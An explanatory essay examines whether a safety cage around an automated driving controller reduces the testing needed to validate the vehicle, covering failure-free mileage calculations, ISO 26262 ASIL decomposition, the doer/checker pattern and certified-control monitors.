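# Does a safety cage make an automated driving system easier to test?

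## What a safety cage is and how much testing a driving system needs

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle without a human at the wheel. Its main part is the *controller*, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into a model of the surrounding traffic, plans a path and sends commands to the steering, engine and brakes. Controllers are complex, and engineers usually build at least part of them by training deep neural networks on recorded data instead of writing rules by hand. Such a network may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can confirm that it is correct by reading through it.

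A *safety cage* is a separate monitor around the controller. When it detects that the vehicle is approaching unsafe conditions, it overrides the controller's action or replaces it with one of its own. Engineers also call it a "safety monitor" or "safety supervisor." The *final system* is the complete vehicle as released, including the controller, cage, sensors and actuators (the brakes, steering and engine).

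If a small program that engineers can check thoroughly keeps the controller from causing a crash, the controller itself may need less checking, which is the appeal of a safety cage. Advocates and critics disagree on the separate question of whether the finished vehicle also needs less testing.

### One emergency, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour, towards a truck that has stalled in its lane. The network that processes the controller's camera images classifies the pale rear of the truck as sky, so the controller keeps the car at the same speed.

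The cage uses radar, which measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing, whatever the object is. A cage that relied on the controller's camera network would repeat the controller's mistakes. Separate sensors are one defence against *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or condition disables both the controller and the cage.

The cage computes the distance the car needs to stop ten times a second. It adds the distance the car covers before the brakes take hold, the braking distance v²/(2a) (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), and a margin. At 20 metres per second, with half a second of delay, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 5 metres, the sum is 10 + 33 + 5 = 48 metres. The cage does nothing while the radar shows a longer distance than this, such as 80 or 60 metres.

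When the car is 48 metres from the truck, the safety cage blocks the controller's command to hold speed and sends a command for full braking instead. The car rolls on for 10 metres, brakes for another 33 and stops about 5 metres short of the truck, just under four seconds after the cage intervenes.

After that, the cage has to keep the vehicle safe without a working controller. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, call this last stage a "safing mission" and compare it to diverting an aircraft. A car needs only a few seconds to reach the side of the road or stop in its lane. Because little else is likely to fail in that time, and stopping the vehicle is a far simpler requirement than driving across town, the equipment for this stage can be simpler and cheaper.

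A situation like this one, which would end in a crash if only the controller acted, is a *hazardous situation*. The cage's *coverage* is the share of hazardous situations in which it prevents the crash. If the controller had instead detected the truck and was about to steer around it into an empty lane, with 45 metres to spare, the cage would still brake, because its rule about stopping distance makes no allowance for a lane change. An action by the cage when the controller needed no correction is a *false intervention*. Here, a driver following closely may run into the back of the car.

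### Checking the action or checking the input

The cage in this example checks what the vehicle is doing, or is about to do, against a rule about distance, speed or position. Koopman and Wagner describe the same arrangement, in which learned software drives and a monitor built from conventional software shuts it down when its outputs or the state of the vehicle become unsafe. They assign every safety requirement to the monitor, so that a failure of the driving software inconveniences the passengers instead of endangering them. In their example, an unmanned vehicle called APD, the monitor triggered a shutdown if the vehicle went too fast. They report good experience with the approach, but add that engineers have to be clever about defining "safe". Setting a speed limit is easy, but it is harder to define safe behaviour at a junction full of cyclists.

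*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes another kind of cage, which checks the inputs to a neural network. It uses *novelty detection* to estimate whether new data resemble the network's training data. If the risk of a wrong answer is too high, the cage switches from the network to a "safe track", a fallback without machine learning.

If low sun bleaches the camera image of the truck until it no longer resembles the training data, this cage triggers, possibly long before the approaching car urgently needs to brake. The cage has no rule about stopping distance and no category for trucks, so if the image looks ordinary but the network misclassifies it, the cage doesn't trigger and the car hits the truck. A cage that checks actions would catch the second case if its own sensor detected the truck, but it would act only once the gap had become short.

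The designer of an input-checking cage also can't rely on the network's confidence alone. Borg and colleagues cite work by Varshney and others on classifiers with a "reject option", which pass doubtful cases to someone or something else. A classifier is normally least confident near the border between two categories, but this holds only where it had many training examples. Where it had few, it can be confident and wrong. A useful alarm therefore has to go off both near the border and where training examples were scarce.

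This difference affects how much testing each kind of cage needs. An engineer can write the stopping-distance rule on one line and check the code against it. A novelty detector's threshold is meant to separate the images the network handles well from those it handles badly, and no one can specify that separation without data. A proof could confirm that the program compares a score with the threshold correctly, but experiments are needed to show whether the score reflects how well the network handles images from, for example, a wet night in Gothenburg.

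### From a 2011 proposal to the Swedish SMILE projects

Later automotive work on safety cages draws on a proposal by Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues in *Safe automotive software* (2011). They wrote it while carmakers were preparing for ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. They argued that driver assistance functions, which brake or steer on their own and depend on complex software, could be very complex or even impossible to certify. They proposed a reference architecture with "adaptive software safety cages" that would combine data from several sensors and permit formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification.

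As Borg and colleagues describe it, the proposal divides a function's operation into a valid area, which engineers consider safe, and an invalid area, which can lead to a hazardous situation. When the function is about to cross into the invalid area, the cage starts a safe action, such as an emergency stop or *graceful degradation*, in which the vehicle continues with reduced abilities. The cage was proposed partly because existing safety arguments depended on a human driver to take over, and future vehicles would not have one. Software was also growing more complex, which made it harder to show that it was free of faults.

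Heckemann and colleagues wanted to use the cage to reduce the safety requirements on the control system. ISO 26262 grades the rigour of development from A to D, using Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs). The cage would meet the high grade so that the controller could meet a lower one, a step known as ASIL decomposition. This reduces the requirements for one component, but does not establish how many miles the finished vehicle has to drive before release.

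In aerospace, a 2014 US Air Force study proposed restraining an autonomous system's behaviour while it runs, so that some checking could be done during operation instead of before release. Borg and colleagues treat that study as the closest to their own.

SMILE, a series of Swedish research projects on machine learning in safety-critical vehicle functions, then took up the idea. The partners in the first project were the research institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and the engineering firms QRTech and Semcon. They carried out a literature review, which grew from 14 papers to 64, six workshops for automotive experts and a survey. Workshop participants often used the simple example of a camera system that detects animals on the road. The car may hit an animal that the system misses, and another car may hit it from behind if it brakes hard for an animal that is not there.

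Borg and colleagues favoured safety cages for three reasons. Workshop participants had strongly encouraged them to explore the idea. The researchers also believed that a safety case, the structured argument that a product is safe enough, was feasible for a cage because the car industry already used the concept in physical vehicles. Finally, they believed that neural network technology was ready to provide the novelty detection. None of these reasons is a measured reduction in testing, and the researchers did not present them as one.

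Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) did hope that a cage would reduce the work. In *SMILE*, the project's public report, they wrote that the complex controller could then follow ordinary quality management, while traditional methods, or possibly formal proof, would deal with the "comparably simple and deterministic" cage. This hope is in tension with the third reason for choosing cages, because if the novelty detector itself depends on neural networks, the cage has some of the difficulty it was meant to contain.

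The cage could also collect the images about which the perception software was least certain, and engineers could use these to decide what training data to gather next. That could make each round of development more productive, but it would also lead to more retraining, and the controller has to be tested again each time it is retrained.

The survey offers limited support for safety cages, which were not among the five solutions respondents rated. It ran from 1 July to 31 August 2017 and received answers from 49 practitioners, 38 of them working mainly in Europe, 20 in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. The researchers recruited through their own network and LinkedIn groups, so the sample does not represent any wider population, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Twenty-nine respondents agreed that their organisations found machine-learned features particularly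 hard to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. Simulated test cases were the highest-rated solution, with 18 respondents calling them extremely promising. The researchers had applied for funding for a second project, built around safety cages, on 13 June, before the survey opened.

The clearest support for cages in the survey came from one automotive architect's free-text answer to a question about *state-space explosion*, the problem that there are far too many possible situations to test. The architect did not expect this to be the main challenge, because any autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails", which Borg and colleagues took to mean something like a safety cage.

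If a safety cage keeps the vehicle below a certain speed and at least a certain distance from every obstacle, testers can ignore whatever the controller might do beyond those limits. But the number of cases to test grows largely because of what happens around the vehicle, which the cage doesn't control. The vehicle can still meet rain, glare, a mattress on the motorway or a child behind a parked van. The cage has to work in each of these situations, so testers still have to test the cage in them, even if they no longer test the controller there.

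The answer may also differ between vehicles. Adler and colleagues, whose work on safety supervisors influenced SMILE, first identify the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation and then tailor a supervisor to each. Borg and colleagues conclude from this that different systems may need different cages. If so, a carmaker could not spread the cost of verifying one cage over all its models.

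SMILE continued for several years. Borg, Bui and colleagues recount in *Public Report SMILE III* (2022) that the second project built several cage architectures, tested them in simulators and developed a framework for comparing supervisors. The work also showed that ISO 26262 alone could not accommodate systems based on machine learning. The third project was meant to turn the concept into a reference architecture and prototypes. It was a two-year project with a budget of about 12.4 million Swedish kronor, according to RISE's *SMILE III*.

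### Verification, validation and effort

*Verification* checks that a component meets its written specification, while *validation* checks that the final system is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it.

A cage that follows the stopping-distance rule can pass verification and still let the car crash. Suppose an engineer completes the verification by correctly proving that the cage always brakes when the gap falls to 48 metres. On an icy road, the car may slow by only 2 metres per second squared, so from 20 metres per second it needs 10 + 100 = 110 metres to stop. It hits the truck even though the cage meets its specification, because the assumption about grip was wrong. Engineers can find this error by examining the whole vehicle in its *operating domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its makers designed it.

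Conventional engineering links specification and testing through the V-model, a diagram that Koopman and Wagner take as their starting point. Specifications run down the left arm of the V, from the requirements for the whole product to the code of a single module. Tests run up the right arm, from the module to the finished product, and each test checks for conformity with the specification opposite it. Machine learning doesn't fit the left arm, because a trained network has no written specification detailed enough for a tester. The training data serve as requirements by default, and no one can say whether those requirements are complete.

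A cage restores part of the left arm of the V model, because somebody has to write down what counts as unsafe. Koopman and Wagner point out that the same definition supplies a pass or fail criterion for tests. A team running a million simulated encounters needs an automatic way to tell which ones went wrong, and it can use the cage's rule. This would plausibly save work, though a team could get the same benefit by writing the rule for its test bench and never installing it in the car.

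*Validation effort* is all the work and money needed to establish a stated safety claim at a stated confidence. It includes road miles, simulated scenarios, analysis, engineers' time, and any work repeated after an update. The definition is broad because a cage that halved the road miles but tripled the analysis might not reduce the total effort, and counting only the miles would hide that.

### How many miles without a crash

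The simplest way to validate a vehicle is to drive it and count the crashes. A short calculation gives the distance it must drive.

Let r be the crash rate that the maker wants to rule out, in crashes per mile. Assume that crashes occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant rate, and that the test miles resemble later driving. The probability of driving n miles without a crash is then e^(−rn) if the true rate is r, and lower if the true rate is higher.

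Now suppose that the vehicle does complete n miles without a crash. If r is large enough for such a run to be very improbable, the run is evidence that the true rate is below r. To claim this with confidence C, the maker needs the probability of a lucky run to be no more than 1 − C:

e^(−rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by r gives the failure-free mileage:

**n = −ln(1 − C) / r**

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the vehicle has to drive about three times the average distance between crashes at the crash rate it is meant to improve on.

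*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), made this kind of calculation famous. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.00 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* repeated this figure for engineers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the industry needed new testing methods beyond test driving.

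Koopman and Wagner give a similar example using New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 medallion cabs covered about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for 2013, which by the formula means a few million miles of driving.

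| Rate to rule out | Miles at 90% confidence | Miles at 95% | Miles at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US road deaths, 1.09 per 100 million miles | 211 million | 275 million | 422 million |
| New York taxi critical crashes, 1 per 134 million miles | 309 million | 401 million | 617 million |
| US reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles | 3.0 million | 3.9 million | 6.0 million |

The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND's calculation uses deaths when it should use fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people for reasons that have little to do with the driver. This objection is sound. The blog counts 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, and applying that ratio lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the required distance to roughly 300 million miles.

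For safety cages, it matters more that the formula applies only to a record with no fatal events, and that such a record is hard to achieve. If one fatal event occurs, the same reasoning requires about 4.74/r miles instead of 3.00/r, which raises the RAND figure from 275 million to about 435 million miles. A vehicle exactly as safe as the human average has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

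The formula also has no term for the vehicle's design, including any cage, because its only inputs are the claimed rate and the confidence. If a controller on its own would match the human death rate exactly, a cage that prevented nine out of ten of those deaths and caused none would raise the chance of driving 275 million miles without a death from 5% to 74%. The test would still require 275 million miles.

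On road evidence alone, a caged vehicle has to drive exactly as far as an uncaged one, so a critic can fairly object to claims that a cage reduces testing. A good cage can still save effort by making a fatal crash during testing less likely. If a vehicle has such a crash at mile 200 million, the team must find the cause, change the design and, in the worst case, start again. To shorten the road test itself, an advocate of cages needs evidence from outside it, such as a proof about the cage or separate tests of the components, and must defend the assumptions that let this evidence replace miles.

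### What the fleets had driven by 2026

In 2016 no developer could drive 275 million miles, but Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, passed that distance in 2026. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Its total through March was about 221 million, which is consistent with the pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026) reported that the total had passed 300 million by late October.

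Waymo has driven enough miles to support firm statements about injuries. It reported that, through March 2026, it had 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than the human benchmark for the same areas, a 94% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has no stake in the company, examined an earlier and smaller set of about 50 million driverless miles. It found that the rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% lower than for human drivers. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash over different periods, so they don't contradict each other.

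Passing 275 million miles does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test. Their formula assumes that the system stays the same, but a total built up over years combines many versions of the software. At 50 million miles a quarter, a fleet of this size needs about sixteen months to cover 275 million miles. If a company updates its software more often than that, no single version will have enough miles unless the company can argue that the older miles still count. The miles also come from five metropolitan areas, so they are weak evidence of how the system drives in snow in Minneapolis. Most importantly, the fleet drove most of them after release, with paying passengers on board, so a company preparing its first driverless vehicle has no such record.

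Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Simulation can stage a rare hazard thousands of times in an afternoon, though Koopman and Wagner ask whether simulated driving is accurate enough. Closed-track tests use the real vehicle, but in a small number of arranged situations. Driving on public roads exposes the system to situations nobody thought to arrange, but the formula shows that this happens very slowly. Koopman and Wagner add *fault injection*, in which testers feed a system corrupted data, such as impossible numbers or clocks that run backwards. In their experience, this commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed.

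In 2026, Waymo also presented its road safety record alongside other evidence. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses the road data to support design decisions, starting with the company's insistence on several kinds of sensor. Waymo's safety update at about 170 million miles mentions a rigorous safety review alongside the performance data. The crash statistics describe the final system and do not separate what the controller got right from what any monitor corrected, so even 300 million miles of data cannot show whether a cage made the vehicle easier to validate.

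### The comparison to be made

A fair test of the advocates' claim compares two versions of the same vehicle, one with a cage and one without, intended for the same operating domain. Both must be shown to meet the same safety target at the same confidence, for example fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. Without a cage, engineers must work on the controller, validate the final system and repeat the necessary work after each update. With a cage, the controller may need less work, but engineers must also verify the cage, test how it interacts with the controller and search for false interventions. They must still validate the final system, which may or may not take less time.

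A safety cage makes an automated driving system easier to test if it lowers the total validation effort needed to support the same safety claim at the same confidence. A cage may make a vehicle much safer and still leave its testing as long as before. The added safety is an excellent reason to install the cage, but it isn't evidence that the cage reduces testing. A maker may also test less because the cage feels reassuring, but it then accepts lower confidence in the safety claim.

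## Can a simple checker take over the burden of proof?

The failure-free mileage is the same with or without a cage, so an advocate who wants a shorter road test needs evidence from somewhere else. A proof about the cage is the obvious candidate. The case for relying on one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking whether an action is safe is simpler than choosing a good action.
2. Engineers can verify a simple checker rigorously.
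3. The checker can always prevent harm, whatever the controller does.
4. The controller therefore needs less rigorous evidence than it would need on its own.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion covers only the controller. Showing that the final system can be validated in less time requires a further step.

### Checking an action and choosing one

The first premise is plausible for planning. A controller crossing a junction compares many possible paths for risk, progress, comfort and legality. A checker only has to establish whether the chosen path comes too close to anything. Koopman (2019), in *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggested that a checker with a fixed, predictable rule might make planning safe even where the planner is unpredictable, but expected more trouble with perception, the step that turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings.

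The checker needs perception too, because it can't tell whether a path is clear without knowing where the obstacles are. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) starts from this difficulty. In aircraft, the controller was hard to trust. The Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one, based on the 747's control laws, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. In a car, interpreting the sensor data is harder and more error-prone than control. A checker that took its list of obstacles from the controller's neural networks would share their mistakes, even if engineers had carefully verified the checker itself.

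The alternative is to give the checker its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues were attracted to this idea at first but later gave it up. They want a checker to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), sensitive (able to prevent crashes in a wide range of conditions) and tolerant (free of needless interventions), and they argue that a conventional one can't be all three.

Their example is a lidar in snow. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect those pulses too. Suppose the monitor brakes when at least 10% of the lidar's points lie within the stopping distance. A motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view won't trigger it. If the designer lowers the threshold enough to detect the motorcycle, snowfall may also trigger the monitor. An algorithm that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve both problems, but somebody would then have to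 verify it.

This argument rests on examples and doesn't prove the general case. Radar largely ignores snowflakes, for instance, so a different sensor might make the filter unnecessary. But the difficulty isn't limited to lidar. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, describe a trade-off between simplicity and permissiveness, meaning how much safe driving the checker allows. A simple checker may require a wide buffer around every obstacle and so keep the vehicle out of an alley only slightly wider than itself. A checker that lets the vehicle into the alley is more complex, so more of the design needs rigorous development.

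### What a small program saves

The second premise is the strongest of the three. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof has about 200,000 hand-written lines and took 25 to 30 person-years, or one person-year for every 330 to 400 lines of code. At that rate, a proof for a 32-line monitor would take about one person-month, and a proof for a million-line controller would take 2,500 to 3,000 person-years. These estimates are rough, because effort doesn't grow in strict proportion to length and better tools have reduced the work, but the difference is very large.

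However, faster proof methods make controllers easier to verify as well as checkers. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, checked the code of seven types of controller for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, including neural networks. They first computed a safe set, the combinations of distance, speed and other quantities from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely. They then checked whether a single step of the controller's code could take the vehicle out of that set. This check took minutes on a standard workstation.

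For functions like these, engineers may not need a cage to obtain a proof. But the method starts from a formally defined state, such as the distance to the car ahead, and does not show that the perception software measured that distance correctly. Nenchev and colleagues present the method as a complement to testing, because tests can examine complex behaviour that the formal model leaves out.

### Splitting a grade D requirement

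The industry formalizes this argument as *ASIL decomposition*, which splits one safety requirement between two independent parts so that at least one can meet a lower grade. Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), gives the rules.

Suppose a carmaker's hazard analysis assigns grade D, the strictest, to the requirement that the car not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. The standard allows three ways to split this requirement. QM stands for quality management, the ordinary development process below grade A, and the letter in brackets is the original grade.

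| Controller | Cage |
|---|---|
| QM(D) | D(D) |
| A(D) | C(D) |
| B(D) | B(D) |

ISO recommends giving the higher grade to the safety mechanism, which is generally smaller and simpler than the function it protects. The first row is therefore the natural choice for a partly learned controller. It is attractive in practice because developing to a lower grade usually takes less labour, time and tooling, according to Automotive SPIN's *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011), a set of slides for practitioners.

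The split is valid only if each part can meet the requirement by itself. The cage must stop the car short of the truck without the controller's help. The controller must also avoid the truck, although its developers may work to a less rigorous standard.

The two parts must also be sufficiently independent, or both keep grade D. Running the same program twice generally doesn't qualify, because both copies contain the same mistakes. In the stalled-truck example, separate sensors help, but engineers would also have to check whether the two parts share a power supply, clock or software library. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), which concerns a now common type of neural network, cites earlier work that verified the independence of redundant subsystems while the system was running.

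Several duties stay at the original grade:

- The switch that decides whether the controller's command or the cage's command reaches the brakes generally keeps grade D.
- So do the brakes, since both parts depend on them.
- The limits on random hardware failures don't change either. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by participants in the drafting of the standard, explains that the method concerns systematic failures, such as design errors, and adds that some companies apply it in ways that depart from its intent.
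- Integration, the work of joining the parts and testing them together, also keeps the original grade. In a worked example on the engineering blog FS Micro, a grade B requirement becomes QM(B) and B(B), but the later integration activities still follow grade B. For the car with the cage, the team would therefore integrate and test the controller and cage together at grade D.

Switching off a faulty function does not make a driverless car safe when it is travelling at 20 metres per second. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out a tacit assumption in the standard that a vehicle is safe once the faulty function is off. Where switching off doesn't prevent the harm, ISO requires evidence that the independent parts will be available when needed. The cage therefore needs power, sensors and brakes that keep working throughout the stop. Automotive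 SPIN adds that both parts must lead to the same safe state, so the team has to decide whether that means stopping in the lane or at the roadside.

Within this framework, Heckemann and colleagues claimed that cages would reduce the safety requirements on control systems. Their claim relied on fusing data from several sensors. If the cage depends on the fusion software, that software must also meet the cage's grade, and the cage becomes more complex than a rule about stopping distance.

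ISO 26262 also covers only hazards from malfunctions, not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A network that classifies a white truck as sky may be working exactly as designed, and so may a radar that loses a stationary truck among reflections from a bridge. Decomposition sets how rigorously engineers must develop each part, but it doesn't measure how often either part will miss a truck.

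### The malicious-controller test

Software engineers call the general arrangement the *doer/checker pattern*. The doer performs the function, and the checker blocks unsafe actions. Only the checker needs high integrity, which means it must be developed to a strict safety standard. The pattern depends on the third premise, that the checker can always prevent harm.

Koopman and colleagues offer a thought experiment for testing whether a checker can take over the burden of proof. Suppose that the doer tries to cause the worst possible harm and knows the design completely. If it could succeed, it is safety-relevant and needs high integrity, as the checker does. The doer here includes every sensor, actuator and piece of software that the designers have classed as unrelated to safety.

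Koopman and colleagues criticise two designs whose weaknesses are easy to overlook. In the first, the cage takes over when the controller stops sending a "heartbeat", a regular signal that it is running. A timer can keep sending that signal after most of the driving software has crashed or begun to produce wrong results, so the cage may not take over. In the second, the designers find the checker too cautious and let the controller overrule it whenever the controller classifies the situation as safe. A faulty controller can then classify a dangerous situation as safe and overrule the checker when the checker is right.

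A cage that brakes but cannot steer, like the one that stopped the car behind the stalled truck, would fail the test, because a malicious controller would steer into something else. If another truck is driving alongside, 1.5 metres away, a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared brings the car into it in one second. The cage's radar points ahead and shows an empty lane, so the cage does nothing. Even if a sensor on the side of the car triggered the cage at once, the brakes would need half a second to take hold. The car would slow from 20 to 17 metres per second in the remaining half second and drop back by less than a metre, so it would still hit the truck.

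The controller could also cause a crash in other ways. It could brake hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind, and a cage that can only add braking cannot release the brakes. It could also steer into oncoming traffic after the cage intervenes, while the car covers the 43 metres it needs to stop.

A cage that can only brake therefore leaves the controller safety-relevant, even if the cage works perfectly against obstacles ahead. Under ISO's rule, too, the carmaker can't use the cage to lower the controller's grade for a steering requirement, because the cage can't meet that requirement on its own.

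The designer could extend the cage to cover steering. A limit on how sharply the car may steer at speed would be easy to verify, but it would block some emergency swerves and wouldn't stop a slow drift across the centre line. A cage that took over the steering would have to know where the road goes and whether the next lane is free, so it would need much of the perception that the designer had hoped to keep out of it.

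Koopman and colleagues allow for the argument that a worst-case test is too harsh because real controllers aren't designed to crash, but they require strong evidence from anyone who claims that the harmful behaviour is unlikely. For a learned controller, evidence about how often it steers into an occupied lane comes mostly from driving and simulation, which the cage was supposed to reduce. Past results may also be misleading, because developers who keep adjusting the controller until the cage stops intervening remove the errors the cage detects but may leave others.

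### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues try to keep the checker simple by leaving the difficult work to the controller. In *certified control*, the controller sends the checker a *certificate* with each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, the sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, an interpretation of those readings, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but can't invent them. The checker tests the certificate against rules that engineers fixed in advance. If it rejects the certificate, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop, according to MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

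The main example is a car driving straight ahead through snow. The controller discards lidar points with few neighbours because they are probably snowflakes. It uses the remaining points to assemble rows that cover the lane ahead, and the monitor checks their distance, spread and density.

The car in the earlier example has a stopping distance of 48 metres and is in a lane 3.7 metres wide. Suppose the designer allows gaps of at most 20 centimetres between neighbouring points in a row and between neighbouring rows. The distance check requires every point to be at least 48 metres away. The spread check requires the rows to reach both edges of the lane and to span the full height of the space the car will pass through. The density check enforces the 20-centimetre limits and also limits how far a point may lie above or below the nominal height of its row, say to 5 centimetres. If the space is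 2 metres high, the certificate needs at least 11 rows of 20 points.

A laser pulse that returns from 48 metres away or more has crossed the space in between without hitting anything. A closer obstacle that was wider than the gaps between points and taller than the gaps between rows would have blocked at least one of these pulses. The monitor therefore doesn't rely on the snow filter being correct. If the filter wrongly discards the points on a fallen branch, it leaves a hole in the grid, the density check fails and the car stops.

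Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale race car. They dropped confetti to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then hung plastic cables in front of the car to imitate branches and altered the controller to filter them out, and the monitor rejected the certificate. These trials show that the mechanism can work, but they didn't measure the rate of missed obstacles or needless stops.

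The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the part of the controller that produced the certificate had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Of those, 2,064 were in general-purpose libraries and only 98 were in the program that generates the certificate. Counting the libraries is reasonable, because engineers would have to trust them if there were no monitor. But by the same logic, the monitor's total should include the Python interpreter that runs it. A production controller would be far larger than this one, which used no machine learning.

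### What the proof left out

The team proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the checks correctly. They also proved the geometrical fact behind the density check. If neighbouring points on a line are at most a distance δ apart, and the first and last points lie within δ of the line's two ends, then any segment of the line longer than δ contains at least one point. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, confirmed this for up to 99 points.

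A short written argument extends this fact from a line to the grid, but it contains a small error. In the argument, the largest vertical gap is the row spacing plus one deviation, which in the example is 20 + 5 = 25 centimetres. However, the points in one row may lie 5 centimetres too low while those in the row above lie 5 centimetres too high, leaving a gap of 30 centimetres. A box 28 centimetres tall could fit in that gap while the certificate passed every check. The designer can correct the claim by counting the deviation twice. The error occurred in the step from the monitor's rule to the physical world, which the automatic prover did not cover.

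The proof didn't cover the sensors, the actuators or the low-level control software, which all have to work for the car to be safe. The lidar version didn't sign its points, although timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 of them would take only 1.4 milliseconds. The monitor assumed that the car was always at top speed, because the model car couldn't measure its speed accurately. The race-car trials used an earlier variant of the monitor, not the code that the team verified.

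Certified control is meant to withstand a malicious controller, so the monitor needs signed readings. It must also get its limits from a source it can trust. Jackson and colleagues list the stopping distance and the permitted gaps among the certificate's parameters, and a malicious controller that could choose these values could set the stopping distance to one metre. An earlier version of *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, solves part of this problem by writing the size of the lane into the code.

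The certificate also proves less than that the road is safe, because it consists of reflected points. A tall, thin pole can stand between the points and go undetected. A paper bag can block the same points as a rock, so the car stops for both. On an empty road, a pulse aimed above the surface may never return, so it adds no point to the certificate. A designer would have to add signed records of missing echoes, then show that a missing echo means empty space and not a dark object that reflects too little light.

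The certificate also takes the position of the lane as given. Jackson and colleagues designed a separate certificate for that, with a monitor that checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. This monitor has 325 lines of code, about a third of the 1,072 in a basic lane-finding controller. The difference in size is much smaller here because the monitor has to interpret an image. The team had not verified the monitor. It caught several errors in recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system, but it also rejected lanes when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the lines.

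Certified control also assumes that the controller can produce evidence for its actions. A single neural network that maps sensor data to steering may have no lane lines or selected lidar points to put in a certificate.

### From the component to the vehicle

If its premises hold, the argument reduces the work of verifying components. A team can develop the controller's obstacle avoidance to a lower grade and concentrate the most expensive work on a small monitor. Part of this saving recurs with each update because a proof about the monitor, unlike the record of earlier miles, remains valid after engineers retrain the controller. This requires that the monitor, its sensors and the form of the certificate stay the same. For a company that retrains its networks often, the recurring saving could exceed the initial one. The size of either saving is uncertain because Jackson and colleagues counted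 lines of code and did not compare hours or costs.

The proof helps much less with the road test. Even if a proven monitor with perfect sensors and brakes prevented every collision with an obstacle ahead, the maker would still have to show that all other kinds of crash combined stay below the target rate. That takes the same 275 million miles without a death. The road test would be unnecessary only if the proof covered every kind of fatal crash, and a monitor that could prevent them all would no longer be simple.

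There is more room to reduce testing in simulation. If the monitor reliably stops the car for obstacles in its lane, testers can run fewer scenarios that vary only the controller's response to them, and use the time to test steering, traffic from behind and the monitor's sensors. They still have to test the controller and monitor together. To justify fewer road miles, the maker would need to measure how often the controller creates a hazardous situation and how often the cage then fails to prevent a crash, and show that combining the two figures is valid.

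## Can the controller and the cage be tested separately and the results multiplied?

A maker who wants fewer road miles can split the crash rate into two figures that are each far easier to measure. Let h be the number of hazardous situations the controller creates per mile, and c the cage's coverage. A crash then takes a hazardous situation and a failure by the cage to deal with it. Leaving aside crashes that false interventions cause,

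**crash rate = h × (1 − c)**

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, or one crash per 100 million miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses this figure for a vehicle as safe as the average human driver. Showing directly that a vehicle meets this target, at 95% confidence, takes about 300 million miles without a crash by the failure-free mileage formula.

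The team could instead show that h and 1 − c are each below 10⁻⁴, which would put their product below 10⁻⁸. To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, it can show each at 97.5% confidence. Since −ln(0.025) is about 3.69, the controller has to drive 36,900 miles without creating a hazardous situation, and the cage has to prevent the crash in 36,900 representative hazardous situations in a row. A fleet of a hundred cars that would need almost 14 years for the direct test could drive the controller's miles in 15 hours.

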